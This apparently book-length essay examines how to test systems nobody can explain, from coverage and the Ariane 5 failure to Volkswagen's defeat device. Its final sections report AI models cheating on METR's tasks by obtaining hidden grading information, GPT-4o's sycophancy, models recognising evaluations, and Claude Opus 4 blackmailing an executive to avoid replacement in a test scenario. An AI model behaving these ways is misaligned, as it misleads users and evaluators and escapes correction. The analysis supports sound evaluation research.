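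Chen and colleagues therefore imitated that process on 231 real faults. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order, kept a test only if it covered something new, and repeated this 100 times. On average, the resulting sets were more likely to detect the fault than random sets of the same size. But when they took sets that did detect the fault and removed the tests that added no coverage, the sets lost a substantial part of their ability to detect it. Coverage seems to be a reasonable guide to what to test next, but a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing.

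### Covering combinations

The engineer can't try all 192,000 combinations of room conditions, but she may not need to. If the robot fails only when the floor is both dark and damp, any night with a dark, damp floor will reveal the fault, however the chairs are arranged. Combinatorial testing relies on this, using a small set of tests in which every pair of values, or every group of three or more, occurs together at least once.

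Three conditions with two values each show how it works. Four nights are enough to cover every pair:

- dry floor, lights off, nobody working
- dry floor, lights on, somebody working
- damp floor, lights off, somebody working
- damp floor, lights on, nobody working

Any two conditions occur in all four of their combinations. The saving grows with the number of conditions. For the eight room conditions above, 80 well-chosen nights cover every pair of values. She needs at least that many because she has to test each of the 10 places where litter collects with each of the 8 chair arrangements. Covering every group of three values takes at least 480 nights (10 × 8 × 6).

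Whether pairs are enough depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger real faults. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that, in reports of medical device failures, a single condition was enough to trigger 66% of the faults, and one or two conditions were enough for 97%. In a web browser, one condition was enough for 29% of the faults, up to two for 76% and up to three for 95%. None of the faults they examined needed more than six.

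Somebody had noticed and diagnosed each of these faults, but people might fail to notice or diagnose a fault that occurs only when nine conditions hold at once. Still, the pattern makes sense for programs that people write, because a programmer rarely makes one decision depend on many conditions. We have no similar reason to expect the pattern in an evolved or trained controller, which may combine all its sensor readings at every step.

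### What can coverage mean for a trained network?

Counting the lines of code that tests run is almost useless for a neural network, because what the network has learned is stored in its weights rather than in the code. The same few lines multiply and add numbers whatever the input, so a handful of inputs can run all of them.

In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a replacement called neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. Each unit, or neuron, in a network produces a number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose number rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. The team used this measure to guide a search for inputs on which similar networks disagreed, and found thousands of mistakes, including cases where a driving network steered the wrong way. Other researchers soon proposed finer versions, such as dividing each neuron's range into sections and counting how many the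 tests had reached.

Later experiments went against the idea. For their 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests designed to increase neuron coverage. They found that these tests exposed fewer defects, looked less natural and drew a narrower range of answers from the network. This is probably because a branch in a program usually represents a distinction the programmer thought important, while an active neuron need not represent anything in particular. Nolfi's modules, which matched no recognisable part of the garbage robot's job, were an early example.

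In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) went back to estimating a rate, the probability that a classifier (a network that sorts inputs into categories) mislabels an input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Their method estimates how often the classifier goes wrong on slight variations of an input, and gives more weight to the parts of the input space that come up more often. They say that earlier researchers who took account of realistic inputs had mostly tried to find as many mistakes as possible, which gives no estimate of the rate. The profile is again the hard part, because even an engineer who can list the room conditions that matter to her cannot write down how often each possible camera image will occur.

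### Covering situations and questions

Testers of vehicles and robots can also count the situations the network has faced, without examining the network itself. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae of the University of York proposed this measure, called situation coverage, in 2015. For a car at a junction, each situation might combine the road layout, the kind of vehicle approaching, its direction and the weather.

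In 2019, Hawkins and Alexander compared tests chosen for situation coverage with random tests on a simple simulated car with planted faults. The tests chosen for coverage were only very slightly better at finding the faults. The researchers expected a larger benefit with more complex software, which is plausible, but they had not tested this.

Whoever makes the list needs to know which situations belong on it. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano and colleagues at Waymo describe drawing test scenarios from records of human crashes, the company's own driving and experts' knowledge of what can go wrong. Each source can fill gaps in the others. For example, records of human crashes won't include accidents that only a driverless car would have.

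For language models, coverage is usually counted by kinds of task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang and colleagues at Stanford, 2022) listed 16 core kinds and found that developers had previously tested the average model on only 17.9% of them. Liang and colleagues raised the figure to 96% by testing 30 models themselves. This made the models much easier to compare, but the 96% measures coverage of their own list, not of the tasks people give the models.

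By 2025 there were better data on what people ask. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues classified a large sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and found that only about 4% concerned computer programming. OpenAI's test GDPval, published the same month, takes its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. It is reasonable to weight tests by what people type or by what employers pay for, but a model could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Requests for help with a weapon would carry little weight under either, so developers have to test for those separately.

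Durand knew enough about propellers to choose five features to vary. The garbage robot's engineer must also choose what to vary, but she can't explain her machine, so her eight room conditions are guesses about what affects it. If the robot's infrared sensors react to warm radiators and heating isn't on her list, she can test every pair of conditions without ever turning the heating on. She may also leave out how long the robot runs. Short tests could have missed slow misbehaviour in the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s, for example.

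The engineer could avoid guessing about rooms by counting the sensor readings her tests have covered, since the controller knows the room only through its sensors. But eight sensors with 100 levels each can produce 10¹⁶ combinations of readings, so she would have to group similar combinations and test a few from each group. That works only if the robot responds alike to all the combinations in a group. Nolfi's controllers didn't always do so, and without a theory of the robot she can't tell where the exceptions are.

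Her best remedy is to test in real offices chosen at random, because radiators, low sun and freshly waxed floors will then turn up about as often as they normally do, even if she hasn't thought of them. She still has to decide which offices to choose from, and her oracle will record only the kinds of failure she thought to look for.

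## Does a test result still hold after something changes?

Ronald and Sipper tell another invented story, about a mayor who wants a scanner at the entrance to city hall that recognises known troublemakers by their faces. The engineer trains a neural network and reports that it recognised 98.5% of faces in laboratory tests, but on its first day at the entrance it recognises only 2.3%.

She eventually traces the problem to the different lighting at city hall. But she can't say what the new light does to the network's neurons and weights, so she can't repair them and has to retrain the network there. She can also vary the lighting in future tests, but she still won't know whether winter hats will cause trouble next.

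A test result describes a particular system doing a particular job in particular surroundings. In the scanner's case, the surroundings changed. The job can change too, when a client revises the specification, and so can the system, when somebody repairs, retrains or updates it.

### New surroundings

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of testing and the conditions of use. Sometimes only the proportions of different conditions change. The garbage robot's engineer could correct for a larger share of cluttered rooms because she had measured the robot separately in tidy and cluttered rooms. The scanner's engineer can't make such a correction because she has no results for the light at city hall.

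Even a change in proportions can make a model much less reliable if one of the conditions was too rare to affect the test result. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, imagines a model that tells Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. To add some invented numbers, suppose it flags 90% of the patients with either disease and no healthy people. In a hospital with one SARS patient for every hundred Covid patients, 99% of the people it flags have Covid, but in a hospital with equal numbers of each, only half do.

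Vandenburgh points out that people may also change their behaviour because they know how a system works. If the office staff learn that a robot picks up paper at night, some may stop using the wastepaper basket. Tests done before the robot arrives can't include this reaction.

Vandenburgh asks a system to withstand only the shifts it can be expected to meet in use. That standard seems reasonable, but it depends on someone predicting those shifts, and the scanner's engineer did not think of the lights.

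### Ariane 5

Engineers can carry over an old result by mistake even when they understand their system well. On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, 39 seconds after its main engine began to ignite. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the unit that measures the rocket's motion. The unit's software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

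One part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the ground crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The project kept it anyway, and the board presumed this was because it seemed unwise to change software that worked.

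While this part ran, it calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number could not reach that limit in the time available. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

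The developers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that might cause one. They protected four and left three unprotected, believing that those three either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. In simulations of whole flights, a stand-in program replaced the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units fully tested already. After the accident, investigators ran the software in a simulation with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

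The Ariane engineers, unlike the scanner's, had a predictive model. They could calculate the new rocket's path and read in the code what a high horizontal speed would do, but nobody combined the two. The board recommended that engineers identify and check every unstated assumption in the code about the values it receives. That is good advice for a program, but an evolved controller also depends on features of its surroundings, and no line of code records which ones. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, worked less well on another chip of the same type.

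### What "proven in use" requires

The Ariane project relied informally on the software's past record. Some companies make the same argument with numbers and claim that a product is "proven in use". *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical case. A company wants to run safety-critical software on an existing operating system, and has logs of about 100 million hours in which the function it needs never failed. By the rule of three, it needs only 30 million failure-free hours to claim, with 95% confidence, fewer than one failure in 10 million hours.

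Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim unless the new use has the same distribution of inputs as the old one. "Not merely similar; but identical," they write. Suppose a certain combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it displays its internal data and stops doing its normal job. If that combination never occurs in the old records but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail each time, even though the inputs otherwise match the old ones.

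An operating system can hardly ever meet this condition. A single run lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything that arrives in between, including the relative timing of the inputs. The same sequence almost never occurs twice, so the company can't show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones.

The pattern of inputs does not have to stay exactly identical for the old test result to be useful. If at most one input in a million falls outside the old pattern, the failure rate can rise by at most one in a million, even if the software fails on all of those inputs. An engineer who can establish such a limit may keep a weaker version of the old claim. This could work for a claim of one failure in a thousand, but is unlikely to work for one in 10 million, because she would have to know the new inputs to a precision of about one in 10 million.

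The company must also show that the software starts each run from a known state, that its chance of failure stays constant, and that somebody noticed every past failure, including any hidden by another fault. It must also show that nothing outside the records influenced the results. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a developer that assured assessors its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

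Some systems can meet all of these conditions, such as nuclear protection systems that return to the same starting state after each action. The garbage robot can't, because its chance of failure changes as its sensors get dusty and its gripper wears, and because some lost notes go unnoticed.

### A sepsis predictor in other hospitals

Hospitals had this problem with a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic, a company that sells medical-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect model scores 1.

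Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found it less accurate than Epic claimed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and got 0.65.

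Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. But Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically useful. The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

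Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four American health systems. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84, depending on the health system. The new one scored 0.82 to 0.92, and did better than the old one in all four. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time its claim was about right.

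Even with a good AUROC, a hospital still can't tell from it which score should trigger the alarm. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged in each system had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss too many cases or raise too many alarms. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own tests, which seems right even for the improved version.

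### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can behave differently under new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 networks to recognise objects in photographs. The networks had the same structure and learned from the same pictures, but each started from different random weights. They all scored very close to 76% on ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tested them on altered photographs, including some made coarse and blocky. On the blocky ones, the average score was only about 20%, and scores varied more than ten times as much between networks as on the ordinary test.

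The average fell because of distribution shift. The wider spread is a separate problem, because nobody could have told from the ordinary scores which networks would cope best. If the scanner's engineer trains a new network and gets 98.5% again, she can't assume it will react to other changes in the same way as the old one. Similarly, seven of the ten robot controllers that Nolfi evolved with the best layout cleared the arena perfectly, but they might not all do equally well on a rougher floor.

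Developers can prepare for some changes by testing several versions under the conditions they expect and choosing the one that performs best. How well that version performs under conditions they haven't thought of is still a matter of luck.

### When the client wants something else

A change of specification doesn't alter the system or its surroundings. The robot behaves exactly as it did before, but some results that counted as successes may now count as failures.

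In the invented test, the robot cleared 144 of the 200 pieces of litter it found, or 72%. Suppose it cleared 96 of 120 scraps of paper and 48 of 80 cans, and the company then decides that the robot must leave any paper with handwriting on it. If 30 of the scraps had handwriting and the robot took 24 of them, those 24 successes become mistakes and the 6 it missed become successes. Under the new rule, the robot handled 126 of the 200 items correctly, or 63%.

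The engineer can work this out from her records if she noted which scraps had handwriting, but if she only counted items, she has to run the tests again. If the new rule requires the robot to put glass bottles in a separate bin, even perfect records won't help, because the robot has never tried to do that. The 72% is still correct under the old rule, but the client no longer cares how well the robot follows that rule.

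Changing what counts as a trial also changes what the test measures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version of Epic's sepsis model scores 0.86 when each hospitalisation counts as one trial, but 0.62 when each prediction does. The lower figure is more relevant to doctors deciding whether to act on an alert.

In classical engineering, changing a specification is routine. Ronald and Sipper describe an engineer who is designing a motel when the client asks for a few more rooms. She lengthens a wing on the plan and checks the cost. A new rule for the garbage robot can mean evolving the robot again, which changes the system as well as the specification.

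### Why a fix can add a fault

Even repairing a known fault can cause new failures. Other parts of the program may have come to rely on the faulty behaviour, or the repair may contain a mistake of its own. Littlewood and Strigini compare this to engineers reinforcing one part of a structure and shifting the strain to another part that wasn't designed for it.

Most reliability growth models assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini accept this assumption for ordinary programs, where good and bad fixes average out, but not for safety-critical ones, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Before an engineer can claim that a repaired program is even as reliable as it seemed just before the last failure, she needs to be confident that the repair added no new fault. The only way they know to get that confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without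 a failure. They report that in some large, old systems, fixes eventually become as likely to make the program worse as better.

Switches in the American telephone network reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when about half of the long-distance calls on AT&T's network failed for nine hours. That is as much downtime as the requirement allowed in 180 years. The company traced the failure to a mistake in an update it had installed a few weeks earlier to help the switches recover from faults more quickly.

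### An update that passed its checks

Updating a trained model can be riskier than repairing a program, because the developer can't see which behaviours the change affects. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model was too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

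The update combined several changes, including one that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour. Including or leaving out each of five such changes gives 32 possible models, so testing the changes one at a time covers only a few of them.

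OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured this eagerness to please, called sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI trusted the good test results over the expert testers' impressions and launched the model.

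The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The user trial was probably a weaker check than it seemed, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Bridge builders, by contrast, can use theory to work out which alterations are small.

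### Which old results survive?

The main argument for a predictive model is that engineers can use it to tell which old test results still hold after a change. Under Durand's similarity law, a designer could use the same propeller charts at a different altitude, as long as she put in the new air density. The list of effects the law neglected also gave engineers a reason to test again when blade tips got close to the speed of sound.

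Without such a model, an engineer has no principled way to decide when to stop retesting. If she retrains the garbage robot so that it no longer pushes cans against heaters, she has to test it near heaters again. But retraining can alter every weight in the network, so she may also have changed how the robot handles paper, damp floors or staplers. She has no theory showing that any of her old results are independent of the weights that changed, so strictly speaking she has to repeat every test.

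For an ordinary program, developers can often tell which test results still hold after a change. If a test runs none of the changed code, it must give the same result as before, provided that the program always does the same thing with the same input. Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold used this reasoning in the 1990s to work out which tests developers need to repeat. The program's structure serves as a modest predictive model because it shows what the change cannot have affected. When applied to a retrained network, the same method selects practically every test, since nearly all of them use changed weights.

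Some changes to an unexplained machine are still less risky than others. Painting the robot's lid is probably safe, although the engineer might check that its sensors can't see the lid. But she is relying on common sense about robots in general, which was not enough for the scanner's engineer to foresee the problem with the lights.

### Testing again, watching and relying on the record

Developers usually reply that they can retest everything. They keep a regression suite, a collection of old tests that they rerun after every change. If the tests run quickly on a computer, it hardly matters that nobody knows which ones are necessary.

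Engineers can also run the old and new versions side by side. If both versions do the same thing on 3,000 realistic inputs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that they differ on at most about 1 input in 1,000. The new version's failure rate can then exceed the old one's by at most that amount. The comparison doesn't need an oracle, because it only checks whether the outputs match. But it works only when the change is supposed to leave behaviour alone, and the result holds only for the operating conditions that the inputs came from.

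Regression suites are useful, but they cover only situations somebody thought of. OpenAI's launch tests included nothing on sycophancy, so the update could pass all of them and still be sycophantic. Suites can also be slow to rerun, as the garbage robot's engineer finds, because each of her tests takes a real night.

Developers can also watch the system in use and undo a bad change. This worked for GPT-4o because many people used it, the problem showed up in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI could restore the old version. It would not have helped Ariane 5, which was destroyed on its first flight.

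Monitoring the garbage robot would catch some problems far sooner than others. If the robot finds 200 items a night, a fall in its success rate from 72% to 60% will probably show within a night or two. But suppose a change doubles the share of valuable papers it loses, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. At 50 such papers a week, the robot would lose an average of 5.2 a year instead of 2.6. The unchanged robot would lose five or more in about 12% of years, so after a whole year the engineer couldn't be sure that the loss rate had risen, even if the researchers reported every loss.

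Another reply is that a new version deserves some credit for its predecessor's record. In conventional engineering, designers make small improvements and let each version run long enough to build its own record. Littlewood and Strigini think this is good practice but warn that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building an electronic flight-control system. A good record can also make people less careful. The Ariane project left the real units out of its flight simulations partly because it trusted the units' earlier tests.

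The predecessor argument works best when designers keep the parts of a system separate. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. The garbage robot could have a simple switch that cuts its motor whenever its bumper touches something hot. If the switch doesn't depend on the controller, the engineer can retrain the controller as often as she likes and still rely on most of her old tests of the switch. Because she understands the switch, she has a principled way to limit how much of it she retests, but this doesn't help with the researchers' notes.

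### What regulators require

Regulators can't demand a new review for every small update, so they have to decide which changes call for one. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has offered manufacturers a way to avoid reapplying by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes they intend to make later.

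The FDA asks for three things in such a plan, under guidance for AI devices that it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The manufacturer describes the specific changes, such as retraining the software on images from a new kind of scanner. It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software and test the result, including the scores that a new version must reach. It also assesses the risks and benefits of each change and of the changes combined. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

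The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the Act's duties for these systems apply, a provider must have each system assessed before putting it on the market, though in many cases the provider does the assessment itself. It must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

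Developers who plan their changes benefit under both sets of rules. The FDA's are stricter because the agency reviews the plan before the manufacturer can use it. Under the AI Act, a provider that assesses its own system also makes the first judgement about whether an unplanned change is substantial. If nobody can explain the system, this is close to circular, because the provider may have to retest it to find out whether it needs to be assessed again. The FDA partly avoids this problem by requiring tests for every planned change, but those tests will cover only the dangers the manufacturer thought of when it wrote the plan.

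A change in a system's surroundings doesn't by itself trigger a new review under either set of rules. A hospital can open a cancer ward without changing its software, and regulators then have to rely on monitoring, which the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out. A higher number of cancer patients was one of the hospital characteristics associated with worse results from Epic's first sepsis model.

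## Can a system score well for reasons that fail in use?

Test statistics predict how well a system will work in use only if it behaves the same way in both settings and a good score means that it did the task. A distribution shift can make its behaviour differ by accident. Optimising the system to do well on the test can also make either assumption false, even if nobody meant to cheat.

Suppose the garbage robot's engineer scores her evolving controllers with the ceiling camera, which can't see under desks. (The numbers are invented.) One controller removes 72 of 100 items and leaves the rest in view, so it scores 72%. Another removes only 40 but pushes 45 under the desks, so it scores 85%, and evolution keeps that one. When she used the camera only to judge a finished robot, this blind spot added seven points to the success rate. When the camera's scores determine which controllers survive,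 the error can grow as large as the robot can make it.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimising for it.

### Satisfying the measure and missing the purpose

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolved programs and simulated creatures scored well in ways they had not intended. In the 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures from simulated blocks, scoring each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which briefly gave them a high speed. To prevent this, he had to let them fall before he started measuring.

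Another case involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order. Their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. If that program passed a million such tests, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 3 in a million, even though it fails on every non-empty list.

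In both cases, the system behaved in the test as it would anywhere else, but the score was wrong. Charles Ofria had the opposite problem, in which the test measured correctly but the systems behaved differently outside it. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

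Ofria found that he was giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. A mutant that stopped copying when it received those inputs passed the test and could still copy quickly everywhere else. Its descendants took over. He then gave the organisms random inputs like those in their normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying, but only part of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The organisms did not understand that they were being tested. Ofria's filter removed the fast copiers it could detect and left the rest to reproduce.

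Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking of 90 submissions, so their collection doesn't show how often this happens. But they think the most common surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately brought about what had happened to Ofria by accident. American regulators measured a new car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car had to follow a published schedule of speeds, the main one lasting about 31 minutes and covering 11 miles.

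In a 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that its supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel car that would both meet the strict new American limit on nitrogen oxides and sell well. From 2006, its engineers developed software that recognised the official tests. The car kept its emissions within the limit during a test but used its emission controls much less on the road.

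*How They Did It* (Contag, Li et al., 2017) explains how this software detected a test. It compared the distance the car had covered over time with stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests, and switched to road mode once the car had strayed from all of them. Volkswagen later added a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. It did so because some customers' cars had developed hardware failures, and its engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system.

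The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* (2014) doesn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two highest emitters were Volkswagens. On a laboratory dynamometer, these two cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, well under the limit of about 0.043. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. The first car therefore emitted about 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

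The laboratory figures came from only two runs of one car and three of the other, but thousands of runs would have given much the same result. They accurately measured how the cars behaved during the official test.

It is sometimes hard to tell a deliberate cheat from an ordinary engineering choice. In the early 1990s, as Contag and colleagues recount, General Motors fixed a stalling problem in Cadillac engines by changing the mixture of air and fuel whenever the air conditioning was on. This pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit, but regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors paid an $11 million fine. A developer who keeps changing a product until it works well and passes the test could unintentionally produce something similar, because problems that occur only outside the test conditions don't affect the result.

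### One model, three scores

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had trouble deciding what should count as success when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. The test was meant to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

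METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the grading tests or the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon varied greatly depending on how it scored these runs.

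| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

If METR counts cheating as failure, it assumes the model can't do the task honestly, though the model may never have tried to. If it counts cheating as success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

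METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. The lowest is probably the most relevant to a customer who wants working software, since a program that passes its tests by cheating may be useless. But a regulator who wants to know the most the model could do can't treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit. METR concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

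METR also says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the amount of cheating it saw is partly a result of the test. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the report, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

### When the answers are in the training data

A language model can also score well because it was trained on the test problems. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public text and code, and many tests use public material, so a problem and its solution can end up in the training data even if nobody put them there on purpose.

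This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault reported and fixed in a public software project. A model gets the report and the old code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for leaks by using one of its models to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems.

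OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. It didn't estimate how many points leakage adds to the score, and remembering a few solutions doesn't prove that it adds many. In one problem, the hidden tests require a parameter with a particular name, which the problem statement never clearly asks for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name.

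This kind of knowledge helps because many of the tests are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests reject correct solutions over details the problem statement doesn't mention, and others check for features that nobody asked for. Because OpenAI chose problems that had caused trouble, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the full set, but the roughly 82 flawed problems still make up 16% of it. If a model that hadn't memorized the answers could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score had recently risen from 74.9% to 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement. A score above 84% might only mean that a model remembers more of the answers.

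### Recognising a test

Models could also behave well in tests because they recognise them, as Volkswagen's cars did. But a model that recognises a test may not behave differently, so researchers need separate evidence that it recognises the test and that it behaves differently.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. The human comparison group reached 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot when the AI was carrying out a task with tools than when it was chatting.

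Other researchers count how often a model mentions the possibility of a test without being asked. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report it published with the model in September 2025, says the model did this in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. This percentage can't be compared with Needham's 0.83. A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, so 13% could underestimate how often the model suspected one. The audit's scenarios were also all artificial, so the percentage doesn't show how often the model would wrongly suspect a test in real use.

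The evidence from 2026 is less precise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, but didn't report how often.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence that behaviour changes too. In one invented scenario, a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This difference doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

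Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the cause more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They edited what a model had written in its reasoning about being tested. The model covertly broke rules less often when its reasoning included the belief that it was being tested than when that belief was missing. After the researchers trained OpenAI's model o3 to stop such behaviour, the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also more often mentioned being tested, so part of the improvement may apply only to tests.

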